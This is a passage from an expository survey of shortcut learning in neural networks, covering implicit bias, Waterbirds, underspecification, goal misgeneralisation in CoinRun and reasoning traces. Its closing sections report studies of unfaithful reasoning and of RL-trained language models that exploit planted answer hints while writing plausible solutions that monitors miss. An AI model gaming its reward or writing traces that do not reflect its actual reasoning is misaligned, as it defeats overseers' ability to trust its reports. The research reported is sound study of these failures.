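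Researchers disagree about which part of the learner causes this preference. Some attribute it to gradient descent. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that large networks could fit their training data in ways that fail on new data, but they often do well on such data even without an explicit penalty on complicated solutions. Many researchers therefore believe that gradient-based training favours solutions that generalise.

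Another view is that the network's architecture favours simple functions even before training. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) proves that deep networks with random weights tend to compute functions that are insensitive to large changes in the input. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) discusses similar work that attributes the preference to how weights map to functions, since randomly chosen weights are more likely to produce a simple function than a complicated one. It also warns that this preference helps only when the data have a simple structure, and will probably do harm on more random data.

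Teney and Hartmann (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, also examined untrained networks and found strong preferences, but not always for simplicity. The preference depended on components such as ReLU units, residual connections (which let a signal skip layers) and layer normalisation (which rescales the signals within a layer). They say that a network built with other components can favour any chosen level of complexity. If so, the claim that neural networks prefer simple rules is too broad, and a developer could change the preference without changing the training algorithm.

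Researchers can test whether networks need gradient descent to generalise by finding one without it, for example by drawing random weights until a set fits the training data. If such networks also do well on new data, gradient descent cannot be the whole explanation for generalisation. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang and others argued that generalisation can be explained without any bias from gradient descent. Teney and Hartmann likewise argue that the usual explanation cannot account for the success of models trained without gradients.

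Researchers are still studying this question. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) approaches it theoretically, and *Deep lifts* (2026) claims that networks can generalise "even with the dumbest optimizer". *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) instead looks for the preferences that work best on real tasks.

The bias in Puli and colleagues' linear problem comes from the loss function and the algorithm together. Gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin rule when the loss falls off exponentially as the margin grows, as the logistic loss does. They note that this does not happen when the loss falls off more slowly, for example as a power of the margin.

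These explanations may all be right, each about different failures. Random search of this kind accepts only networks that fit every training example, so it can show which of the fitting rules an architecture favours. That is relevant to the linear problem, where the learned rule fits the whole training set by memorising the exceptions. It cannot explain the XOR network, which gets nearly all the minority examples wrong. The better explanation there is that gradient descent learns the shortcut first, and the logistic loss then does little to make the network learn anything else.

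## How to tell whether the task or the training algorithm is responsible

LaBonte and Muthukumar could trace their network's mistakes to its training because they had chosen the target rule and made the data themselves. A developer whose model fails on real data has less information, but can narrow down the cause by asking five questions.

| Question | What "yes" supports | What "no" supports |
|---|---|---|
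| Do the training data contain examples on which the shortcut and the target rule give different labels? | A learner could have told the two rules apart | The data are at fault, since only luck or prior knowledge could have helped |
| Does the rule that best meets the objective use the shortcut? | The objective or the data are at fault, since a better learner would use the shortcut too | The shortcut was unnecessary |
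| Does another learner succeed with the same data and objective? | The first learner is at least partly at fault | Very little, since an untested learner might succeed |
| Does the same learner succeed on altered data? | The learner can find the target rule, and the original data contributed to the failure | The learner may be unable to find the rule at all |
| Can someone recover the core feature from inside the trained model? | The model has the feature but gives it too little weight | Training may never have picked up the feature |

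Comparing learners is of little use if the data do not distinguish the intended rule from the shortcut or if the objective favours the shortcut, so both checks come first.

In artificial problems, a developer can calculate the best rule for the objective and check whether it uses the shortcut. With real data, a developer can remove the shortcut from the inputs, train a second model on the remaining inputs, and compare the two models on ordinary held-out data. If the second model scores just as well, the objective does not require the shortcut. A lower score is harder to interpret, because either the core feature is noisy or the learner is bad at extracting it.

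A fair comparison of two learners also requires that both receive the same information. Many methods for reducing shortcuts use labels that mark the exceptions, so their success does not show that ordinary training was at fault. Hermann and colleagues met this standard in an experiment that changed only the activation function.

### Two learners on the XOR data

The XOR data are good to test these questions on because everything about them is known. As before, every input number is $+1$ or $-1$, the label is $-x_1x_2$, and the shortcut $x_3$ usually matches the label. Here each input has 100 numbers, and one example in ten is an exception, where $x_3$ does not match the label.

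LaBonte and Muthukumar trained a ten-unit network with these settings on 5,000 fresh examples at every step, and it came to rely on the shortcut. The first batch would have contained about 500 exceptions to the shortcut, so the two rules can be told apart from the data. The XOR rule is never wrong, so the objective does not favour the shortcut either.

For the second learner, take a program that tries a list of candidate rules and returns one that fits every example. Its list contains each single number and each product of two numbers, with either sign:

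$$2\left(100 + \frac{100 \times 99}{2}\right) = 10{,}100$$

The program can go wrong only if an incorrect candidate fits the whole sample. Nearly all of them match the label on half of the inputs. For example, $x_1$ matches $-x_1x_2$ only when $x_2$ is $-1$. There are three other incorrect candidates: $x_3$, which matches 90% of the time, $-x_3$, which matches 10% of the time, and $x_1x_2$, which never matches. The chance that at least one incorrect candidate fits all $n$ examples is therefore at most

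$$0.9^n + 0.1^n + \frac{10{,}096}{2^n}$$

With 45 examples, the first term is 0.0087 and the others are negligible, so the program finds the XOR rule with a probability of about 99%. About 20 examples are enough to eliminate nearly all of the long list. The rest are needed to make it likely that at least one is an exception that eliminates $x_3$.

The network might have learned XOR eventually. In the idealised model of a single unit, once the shortcut has settled, the XOR weights overtake it after about 370 steps at the step size used here, or about 1.8 million examples in batches of 5,000. Smaller batches would narrow the gap in this comparison, but it would still be very large.

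The search program had an advantage over the network because its candidate list was built using the fact that the label was a single number or a product of two. Suppose the list instead contains the product of every possible subset of the 100 numbers, with either sign, which makes $2^{101}$ candidates. Every incorrect candidate still matches half of the inputs, apart from the same three, so 108 examples are enough for the same 99% success rate. The program does not even have to try the candidates one by one. If it writes $+1$ as 0 and $-1$ as 1, each example becomes a linear equation modulo 2, and it can solve the equations directly.

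The program needed to know that the label was a product, but not that the product had only two terms. It would fail if the label were a majority vote of three of the numbers, for example. A developer could guard against this by also training the network and keeping whichever rule makes fewer mistakes on held-out examples. On the XOR data, this combined learner would choose the search, which is always right, over the network, which is right about 90% of the time. On other problems it would usually return the network, although setting aside examples for the comparison would leave slightly fewer for training. This is a reasonable case for blaming the network's training, although somebody still had to think of trying products.

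### Looking for the core feature inside a trained network

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the core feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* using Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In the standard training set, 240 of the 4,795 pictures have a background that doesn't match the bird.

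The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image network, on the worst group after training on each of four versions of the data. In three versions, the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. In the fourth, the birds appeared against plain grey.

| Training pictures | Tested on birds with backgrounds | Tested on birds against grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
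| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds against grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The training method can produce a good classifier, since it did well on balanced data. With the background removed, the networks trained on unbalanced data recognised birds almost as well as those trained on balanced data, and this included the network whose training set had no exceptions. That network could use both the bird and the background, but it had no way to learn that the bird mattered more.

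Poor accuracy on the worst group does not by itself prove that a model uses a shortcut. The network in the last row trained only on grey backgrounds, so it cannot have learned that water indicates a waterbird. Yet when tested with the backgrounds restored, it scored 75.2% on its worst group, about the same as the network trained on 95% matching pictures. The unfamiliar scenery must have lowered its accuracy in some other way.

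These networks had also trained on ImageNet beforehand, which may be where they learned to recognise birds. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the test without pretraining, on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. The bottom image always determined the label. When the top digit also always matched the label, the networks relied completely on that digit and scored 0% on the worst group. But a simple classifier trained on the networks' internal features still identified the bottom image accurately when that image was another digit or an item of clothing. The classifier did much worse with cars and trucks, unless the top digit didn't match the label in 1% or 5% of the training pictures.

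Kirichenko and colleagues therefore tried a simple repair. They replaced the network's last layer, which gives each internal feature a weight and adds up the results, and left the rest of the network unchanged. They trained the new layer by logistic regression on a small held-out set with equal numbers of pictures from every group.

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
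|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in how the model weights its features, not in the features themselves. This locates the fault within the model but doesn't show that the learner could have avoided it. The new layer was trained on data that the old one lacked, and someone had to label the groups to balance them.

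The averages even favour the original layer. They weight each group by its share of the training data, so they estimate accuracy on the training distribution. By that measure, the original Waterbirds network was almost four points better. The network recognises birds imperfectly, and the background supplies some of the missing information. If a developer takes those imperfect features as given and wants high average accuracy, using the background is probably right. If she still dislikes the result, her complaint is with the objective.

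A better learner could have helped even without extra data. The output penalty that Puli and colleagues tested raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by almost ten points without group labels. This was still about 14 points below the 92.9% achieved with balanced data. On Waterbirds, the learner explains some of the failure, but the data and the objective probably explain more.

Retraining the last layer also has limits. When texture and shape conflict, ImageNet classifiers tend to go by texture, and ResNet-50 went by shape only 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training a whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%, so the earlier layers evidently mattered too. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that, on medical data,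 the method can improve results on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

A developer can train a network several times with different random seeds, which set choices such as its starting weights, and see whether every model fails in the same way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, used this to distinguish two kinds of failure. In a *structural* failure, the best rule for the training distribution has to use the shortcut. In an *underspecified* failure, many rules score about equally well on that distribution, and the training procedure returns an arbitrary one.

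Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic. Let $\beta$ be the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and $D$ the average number of days for which they are infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

We can estimate $\beta - 1/D$ from early case counts, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. A disease with $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 5$ grows by the same 0.3 a day as one with $\beta = 0.4$ and $D = 10$. But in the model, about 23% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 40% at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent and found that the forecast depended on the starting value of $D$.

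No other method could have recovered $D$ from those counts, so a bad forecast isn't the learner's fault, even though the starting value is part of the learner. Separate information about how long patients stay infectious would help.

They also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary pictures did little to predict its score on pixelated ones, so ordinary testing could not identify the more robust copies. But average accuracy fell by 56 points, far more than the copies differed from each other. Most of this failure was therefore common to all 50 and needs an explanation other than the seed.

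D'Amour and colleagues tested how strongly language models rely on a familiar shortcut, the association between professions and gender. They pretrained BERT five times and then trained each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are, which produced 100 models. They checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", did the same for other professions, and compared these preferences with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, but they all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the task itself. The task therefore did not require a strong reliance on gender, since some models performed about as well without it.

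If some seeds avoid a shortcut and score just as well, the objective does not require that shortcut. If every seed takes it, the objective may require it, or the training method may favor it whatever the seed. The XOR network, for example, would probably learn the shortcut with any seed, since LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem holds for nearly all random starting weights, yet the best rule for that task does not use the shortcut.

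### The agent that ran past the coin

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. It has no labelled examples, but the same questions apply to the situations in which it trains. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is for reaching the coin. The agents trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The coin was always at the far right.

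Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that in a new environment the agent remains capable but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. It differs from a loss of skill, in which the agent would die or get stuck.

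To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$ through its environment. One is that the agent is pursuing some goal $R$, and the other is that it is following some fixed set of responses $d$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each goal or set of responses is beforehand. An agent counts as having misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and the first probability is higher. The measure gave sensible results on paths constructed in a small grid world, but it takes too much computation to use on a game like CoinRun, where the only evidence is that the agent kept reaching the end of the level.

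The first question points largely to the task, because no training level separated "go to the coin" from "go to the right". Both rules earned the full reward, so nothing in training could show that one of them was wrong. However, the agent collected the coin slightly more often than a policy that could not see it. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, also found that an agent trained this way did slightly better than expected, and suggested that it may merely have been good at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

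When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often in the test, and increasing that share helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result from a replication, in which agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. The learner could therefore acquire the intended goal, and the original levels were the main problem.

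Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, a mouse in a maze, to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. After training, the mouse went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. These mazes ruled out the rule "go to the corner", but going to the region and then looking for the cheese would have worked in all of them. The mouse's continued reliance on location therefore does not show that the learner ignored evidence. A developer has to specify the shortcut exactly before counting the training examples that contradict it.

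The learner still affects which shortcut is learned when more than one fits the data. The CoinRun agent had an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward would follow. Both trained on the same levels, so the levels cannot explain why they learned different shortcuts. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. But when the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far.

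Proposed remedies often change more than the learner. *CoinRun* describes an agent that generalised correctly after training on ordinary levels, but the agent kept learning in the test levels, without rewards. There it encountered coins in other places, so its success does not show that a better learner could have managed with the original levels alone. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) changes the objective instead. An agent's regret on a level is the difference between the most reward it could have got and the reward it gets, and a minimax-regret objective minimises the largest regret on any level. A rare level with a misplaced coin then matters as much as a common one. But if every available level has the coin at the end, going to the coin and going to the end both have zero regret, so the new objective cannot separate them either.

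### When changing either the data or the learner would have prevented the failure

The XOR network failed when 10% of the examples were exceptions. LaBonte and Muthukumar found that the same network learned XOR when exceptions were common enough, and the search program succeeds even at 10%. Changing either the data or the learner would have prevented the failure, so both were causes in the ordinary sense of the word.

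Blaming either the task or the training algorithm requires holding the other fixed. Someone comparing training methods on the same data finds that the network did worse than it could have, while someone who has to use a particular network concludes that the data had too few exceptions to the shortcut. Neither conclusion refutes the other, because the two people are answering different questions. They can still disagree, but only about what each could reasonably expect.

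One view is that developers must supply data that separate the rules, because a learner has no other way to find out which one they want. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That is a failure only if the developer cared about shape rather than colour, and nothing in the training indicated which she cared about. The same problem arises with Waterbirds, where Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks to name the background instead of the bird and got similar results. A built-in preference for birds would therefore help with one task and hurt the other. The missing data can also be easy to supply, as when the coin was moved in 2% of levels.

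But developers can only separate rules they have thought of. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin because they already suspected that its position mattered. In the SimpleLogic problems, nobody could list all the misleading regularities. Collecting data more carefully doesn't always help, either. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that come from careless sampling, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds, from those that exist in the world. Waterbirds do spend more time near water, and a perfectly representative sample would preserve that correlation. A developer who wants balanced data therefore has to make the sample deliberately unrepresentative.

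The other view is that a good learner should start with the right inductive biases. Langosco and colleagues point out that complex environments nearly always contain a proxy for the intended goal, so they expect goal misgeneralisation to depend mostly on whether the learner's biases lead it to such a proxy. D'Amour and colleagues likewise call for ways to steer training towards biases that suit each application, and their results suggest that this need not reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. Suitable biases would also help with shortcuts that no one has noticed, whereas adding examples of known exceptions may not.

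Whether a learner should prefer shape over colour, or birds over backgrounds, depends on what somebody wants in each application. Building in a preference is another way for the developer to supply information, and she can choose the wrong preference, just as she can choose the wrong training examples.

The case for a better learner is strongest when the data already contained evidence against the shortcut. In the XOR data, hundreds of exceptions in a single batch contradicted the shortcut and another rule fitted all of them, but the network still did not learn that rule. A general-purpose learner should be able to find it without being told what the developer has in mind. It would be unreasonable, however, to expect an agent to know that the coin matters when reaching the end of the level has always earned the same reward. Cases like Waterbirds fall in between, because there are only a few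 exceptions and the model's imperfect view of the birds makes the background useful. In such cases, it makes more sense to estimate how much the output penalty and balanced data would each improve the result than to attribute the failure to one cause.

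## What richer supervision changes

Many of the remedies so far gave the learner more examples on which the shortcut fails. A teacher who knows the target rule can also pick each example for what it teaches, answer the learner's questions, or write out the steps from the input to the answer.

### Learning by asking questions

Exact learning comes from Dana Angluin's 1988 paper *Queries and Concept Learning*, in which the learner can ask a teacher two kinds of question. In a *membership query*, the learner picks an input and asks for its label. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a rule, and the teacher either confirms that the rule is right on every input or gives an input on which it is wrong.

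With either kind of query, the learner can distinguish $h_{\geq}$ from $h_{>}$ without waiting for a tie to appear at random. It can ask for the label of a tie, or it can propose $h_{>}$. If the target is $h_{\geq}$, the teacher's counterexample to that proposal must be a tie.

Equivalence queries can be far more powerful than membership queries. Suppose the target either labels every 100-bit string 0 or labels one secret string 1 and the rest 0. A learner limited to membership queries has to ask about strings one at a time, possibly all $2^{100}$ of them. A learner that can make equivalence queries needs only one. It proposes "always 0", and the teacher must either confirm the rule or reveal the secret string.

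This shifts the hard part to the teacher, who has to know where a proposed rule goes wrong. If the rule is a trained network, its errors may be very hard to find, as they were for the transformers that failed on only a handful of sums. György and colleagues suggest automating some of this work by searching for inputs that make a model fail and adding them to its training data.

### Eight examples that teach a comparison

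A teacher can also prepare all the examples in advance. A *teaching set* is a set of labelled examples from which a particular learner returns exactly the target rule. György and colleagues proved that $2d+2$ examples are enough to teach the maximum-margin classifier any linear rule on $d$ bits, and their proof works for any finite set of inputs.

Imagine first that the classifier trains on every possible input. It looks for the weights $w$ with the smallest sum of squares such that, for every input $x$ labelled 1 and every input $x'$ labelled 0,

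$$w \cdot (x - x') \geq 2$$

Only the pairs for which the left side is exactly 2 determine the solution. By a standard result in optimisation, $w$ is a sum of their differences, each multiplied by a number that is not negative:

$$w = \sum_i \lambda_i (x_i - x_i'), \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0$$

There may be an enormous number of these pairs, but $w$ has only $d$ components, so by Carathéodory's theorem it can be built from at most $d+1$ of the differences. Those differences involve at most $2d+2$ inputs. If the classifier trains on just these inputs, $w$ still satisfies every condition and is still a sum of this form, so it is still the solution.

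For $h_{\geq}$ with 3-bit numbers, the formula allows 14 examples, but eight are enough:

| Label | Numbers compared |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0, 1 and 1, 2 and 2, 3 and 3, 4 and 4 |
| 0 | 0 and 1, 1 and 2, 3 and 4 |

From these, the maximum-margin classifier finds weights in the proportions 4, 2, 1, −4, −2 and −1, with a threshold between 0 and −1, and it labels all 64 inputs correctly. The examples compare the number just below each power of two with that power, and each of these numbers with itself. The same pattern gives 149 examples for 50-bit numbers.

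The set depends on the target. To teach $h_{>}$, the teacher would have to label the ties 0 and add pairs in which LEFT is larger by one.

Whether data separate the target from a shortcut also depends on which rules the learner can return. All eight examples fit the shortcut "answer 1 if the two numbers are the same", which gives the wrong answer for 7 and 2. The maximum-margin classifier learns the exact rule from these examples and cannot return the shortcut, because the shortcut isn't linear. A multilayer network can return the shortcut and still fit all eight examples.

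György and colleagues likewise expect a multilayer network to do very badly on such a small set. They say more powerful learners need larger teaching sets, which may be infeasible to compute. A language model must also learn the language in which people state the problems, so the teacher controls only part of its training data.

### Why steps can be easier to learn than answers

A reasoning trace gives the learner more information about each example rather than more carefully chosen examples. György and colleagues expect this to help when the individual steps are easier to learn than the whole task. The task of comparing numbers shows why a trace can help and how it can fail to.

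One method works from the lowest bit to the highest and writes down, after each bit, the answer for the part of the numbers covered so far. Let $L_i$ and $R_i$ be the $i$th bits of LEFT and RIGHT, counting from the lowest. The entry after bit $i$ is

$$s_i = \begin{cases} L_i & \text{if } L_i \neq R_i \\ s_{i-1} & \text{if } L_i = R_i \end{cases}$$

The starting value $s_0$ is 1 for $h_{\geq}$ and 0 for $h_{>}$, and the last entry is the label.

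The two rules now produce different traces whenever the lowest bits match, which happens in half of all random examples. Ten examples are enough to tell the rules apart with 99.9% probability, however long the numbers are. Each step depends on only three bits, so it has eight possible cases. Ten traces for 50-bit numbers contain 500 steps, which will almost certainly cover all eight. A learner that applies the same step at every position then has all the information it needs to compute exact answers.

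The trace could instead start from the highest bit and record that the numbers are equal so far until it reaches a difference, which settles the answer. This is a sensible way to compare numbers, but both rules produce the same trace unless the numbers are tied to the end. A learner with a thousand of these traces for random 50-bit numbers would still have to guess about ties. Traces can remove underdetermination only if the rules lead to different steps on ordinary examples.

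### Teaching forward chaining

György and colleagues tested traces on SimpleLogic problems. BERT, trained on answers alone, had done badly on these when the test problems came from a different generator. They trained two versions of a ten-layer transformer on rules-first problems. One learned to give only the answer, while the other learned to write out forward chaining before answering: the known facts, a rule whose conditions hold, the new fact, the updated list of facts, and so on. A program generated new problems throughout training, with 5 to 20 adjectives, up to 40 rules and a depth of up to 6.

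The model that wrote traces had an accuracy of 1.0 on new rules-first problems and 0.999 on labels-first problems. György and colleagues report that it did much better than the answer-only model on both kinds but had still not learned exactly. The test used 2,048 problems, so a score of 0.999 means only a few mistakes. Even a perfect score would not prove exact learning, because a model that errs once in a thousand problems would get all 2,048 right about 13% of the time.

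Without a trace, the model has to carry out up to six rounds of forward chaining internally, and counting the rules is an easy way to guess the answer fairly well. With a trace, it only has to find, at each step, a rule whose conditions are all in the list of facts it has just written. The number of rules does not indicate which fact comes next. At the end, the model can answer by checking whether the query is on the list. The shortcut therefore helps little with most of what the model has to predict, which probably explains much of the improvement.

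This advantage also has some theoretical support. Vompa and Tammet cite Kim and Suzuki's *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2025) as evidence that transformers can efficiently learn tasks that require many sequential steps if they write the steps out. They say that learning such tasks directly can take exponentially many gradient descent steps. Besides traces, the choice of training problems can also help. György and colleagues cite *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025), which proves that a suitable mixture of short and long problems helps a model learn to apply several functions in succession.

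### Removing the cues without showing the steps

Vompa and Tammet tried three changes to training to get models to answer correctly without writing anything beforehand. The first was to add pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers, to weaken cues such as the number of rules.

The second change was two-way attention. A typical language model reads from left to right, so when it processes a rule, it cannot use a fact that appears later. With two-way attention, the model can use the whole problem when it processes each word.

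The third was joint training on answers and traces, in which each problem in the training text is followed by both a direct answer and a trace. The model learns to produce each from the problem alone, without using the other, so at test time it can give the direct answer without a trace.

The table shows the accuracy of eight-layer models that trained on rules-first problems and answered directly. The test problems had depths of up to 6 and at most 30 adjectives.

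| Changes | New rules-first problems | Labels-first problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 56.8% |
| Paired problems | 55.7% | 58.2% |
| Two-way attention | 89.2% | 56.8% |
| Paired problems and two-way attention | 83.3% | 65.6% |
| Joint training | 92.6% | 66.3% |
| Joint training and paired problems | 93.0% | 77.7% |
| Joint training and two-way attention | 98.4% | 81.0% |
| All three | 98.4% | 85.7% |

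Vompa and Tammet trained eight more versions with extra layers that process each word separately. Averaged over all 16 versions, joint training added 18.9 points on labels-first problems and two-way attention added 8.4. When the model also had joint training, paired problems added 7.1 points on average, with gains ranging from 4.7 to 11.4. Without joint training, they reduced the score by 0.6 points on average, but the effect ranged from a gain of 8.8 to a loss of 9.9.

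With the paired problems alone, the model's accuracy on the kind of problem it had trained on fell from 87.9% to 55.7%, not much better than guessing. The pairs had made the simple cues nearly useless, but the model did not learn forward chaining instead. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model relying entirely on such cues has nothing useful left to learn from once they are gone.

This is evidence that the data was not the only cause of the failure. If misleading regularities were the only obstacle, weakening them should have helped the model find the right rule. The model still had 1.4 million training problems with correct answers, and forward chaining produces every one of those answers. The model failed because its training method could not find forward chaining from the answers alone, and the traces made up for that.

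The effect of two-way attention is more direct evidence that the learner is partly at fault. Adding it to joint training raised accuracy on labels-first problems from 66.3% to 81.0% with the same problems, answers and traces, so left-to-right attention caused part of the failure. The data also mattered, since adding paired problems raised accuracy further, to 85.7%.

Adding the pairs doubled the number of training problems, which might have explained that last gain. Vompa and Tammet checked this by halving the original set before adding the pairs. Over three runs, average accuracy was 76.9% without pairs and 85.1% with them, so the amount of data was not the reason. However, the gain varied a lot between runs.

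Putting the answers and the traces in separate training examples gave 85.3%, almost the same as the combined format, so the benefit seems to come from the traces themselves.

Joint training helped only if the model had enough layers to carry out the steps internally. On labels-first problems of depth 3, two-layer models scored about 55% with or without joint training. On problems of depth 2, it raised the accuracy of four-layer models from 56.0% to 71.1%. At the problem depths used in training, 128-layer models were about as accurate when answering directly as when writing out the steps.

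### What happens on larger problems

Forward chaining works the same way for 60 adjectives as for 30, and for twelve rounds as for six, so a model that had learned it exactly would be unaffected by the size of the problem. The next table shows how the eight-layer model with all three changes did on labels-first problems larger than those it was trained on.

| Adjectives | Depth | Direct answer | With written steps |
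|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 | Up to 6 | 85.7% | 97.4% |
| Up to 30 | 7 to 12 | 62.7% | 87.1% |
| Up to 60 | Up to 6 | 80.9% | 88.2% |
| Up to 60 | 7 to 12 | 55.4% | 60.8% |

Written steps helped in every row, but the last score is not far above guessing. Either the model had not learned a procedure that works at every size, or it could not carry it out reliably for long enough. Even rare errors add up over a long trace. If a model gets each step right 99.5% of the time, independently, it completes 30 steps without a mistake only 86% of the time.

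Even the 97.4% in the first row is well below the 0.999 that György and colleagues report. Their model was larger and their problems smaller, which may explain the difference.

### Tests of existing language models

György and colleagues cite many failures of well-known language models on easy deductions, including counting, simple ciphers, and word problems about family relationships that require only adding or subtracting small numbers. On one set of travel-planning problems, GPT-4 succeeded 0.6% of the time. These results, from 2025 or earlier, support the claim that language models of that period reasoned unreliably, but they don't show which of these tasks current models still get wrong.

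Vompa and Tammet tested open-source language models with about 30 billion parameters on SimpleLogic problems of depth up to 6. The prompt explained forward chaining. When the models had to answer immediately, their accuracy on labels-first problems was close to 50% at depths of 2 and above. When they could write out their steps, Qwen 3 scored above 90% on both kinds of problem, but Granite still did poorly.

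The models' immediate answers resemble BERT's failure, but a model that guessed would get the same score. The answers are therefore not evidence that the models used the number of rules or any other shortcut. They also do not show that the models cannot reason, since at least one usually succeeded when it could write out its work. The test measured how well the models followed a method in the prompt, not whether they would have chosen that method themselves.

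### Written steps that do not lead to the answer

A model can also write a trace that doesn't affect its answer. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) studied this in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, using arithmetic in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. A training example might turn 2 × 9 − 19 into 18 − 19 and then into 96. To test whether a small transformer used the middle step, they replaced the 18 with a random number and checked whether the answer changed.

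The model can calculate the answer from the middle step, or ignore that step and calculate it from the original expression. When all the training examples are correct, they fit both methods equally well, but the models learned to use the middle step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simple rules, since the middle step leaves only one operation to do. When they made the original expression more complicated, the models kept using the middle step even when more of those steps contained errors. The same preference leads networks to a shortcut on the XOR data, but it helped them here.

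The result changed when the training data had enough errors in the middle step. In one experiment, the original expression contained an error in about 1% of the examples and the middle step in about 10%. The model used the middle step early in training but eventually stopped using it. Relying on the original expression worked better under the training objective because it led to the recorded answer more often. Cleaner traces could have prevented this change, but better training would not have.

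Wang and colleagues also looked at problems in which one number often gives away the answer, such as a 0 in the final multiplication. They conclude that such cues encourage models to skip the middle step, but their test is not well suited to showing this. If the last operation is multiplication by 0, the right answer is 0 whatever the middle step contains, so changing that step would not change the answer even for a model that uses it correctly.

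Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence about cues in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*. They trained language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters by rewarding correct answers, and in one experiment they numbered each maths question with its correct answer. The models learned to exploit this hint and earned more reward than models trained without it. But in the comparison reported for one of these models, it failed when the researchers removed the hint or made it misleading.

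The models still wrote plausible solutions. To find out when a model had settled on an answer, the researchers stopped it at different points and made it answer immediately. When a model was relying on the hint, it tended to be confident of its answer early, before the written steps could have justified it. When it solved the problem without the hint, its confidence rose more gradually.

Someone reading the solutions could easily miss this. Zhang, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to identify the shortcut solutions from their text. On programming questions where the prompt began with the answer, its F1 scores for the three models were between 0.22 and 0.38, where 1 is perfect. Two reward models, which score responses during training, also tended to accept shortcut solutions that looked convincing.

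These experiments used small models and planted hints, so they don't show how often larger models do the same thing. They do show that a trace protects against shortcuts only if the training checks the steps. György and colleagues trained their model to reproduce every step of forward chaining. In the experiment with question numbers, the reward depended only on the final answer. Copying the question number scored best because it always earned the reward, while honest attempts at hard problems sometimes failed.

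### Whether exactness is a sensible goal

The trace experiment partly supports the objection that existing methods may become good enough without a change of goal. The model that reached 0.999 was trained by ordinary next-word prediction on randomly generated problems, the statistical approach that György and colleagues blame for unreliable reasoning. Better supervision removed most of the errors without a new kind of learning. But the remaining errors, and the much larger ones that Vompa and Tammet found on bigger problems, support György and colleagues' point that a high average score does not make a model exact.

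Another objection is that nobody could tell whether a model had learned a task exactly. Checking a network that compares two 50-bit numbers might require testing all $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) inputs. As partial remedies, György and colleagues suggest studying a network's internal workings, using other programs to search for its mistakes, requiring answers in a fixed format to remove ambiguity, or designing networks that are easier to verify. They also argue that exactness is worth aiming for even when nobody can confirm it.

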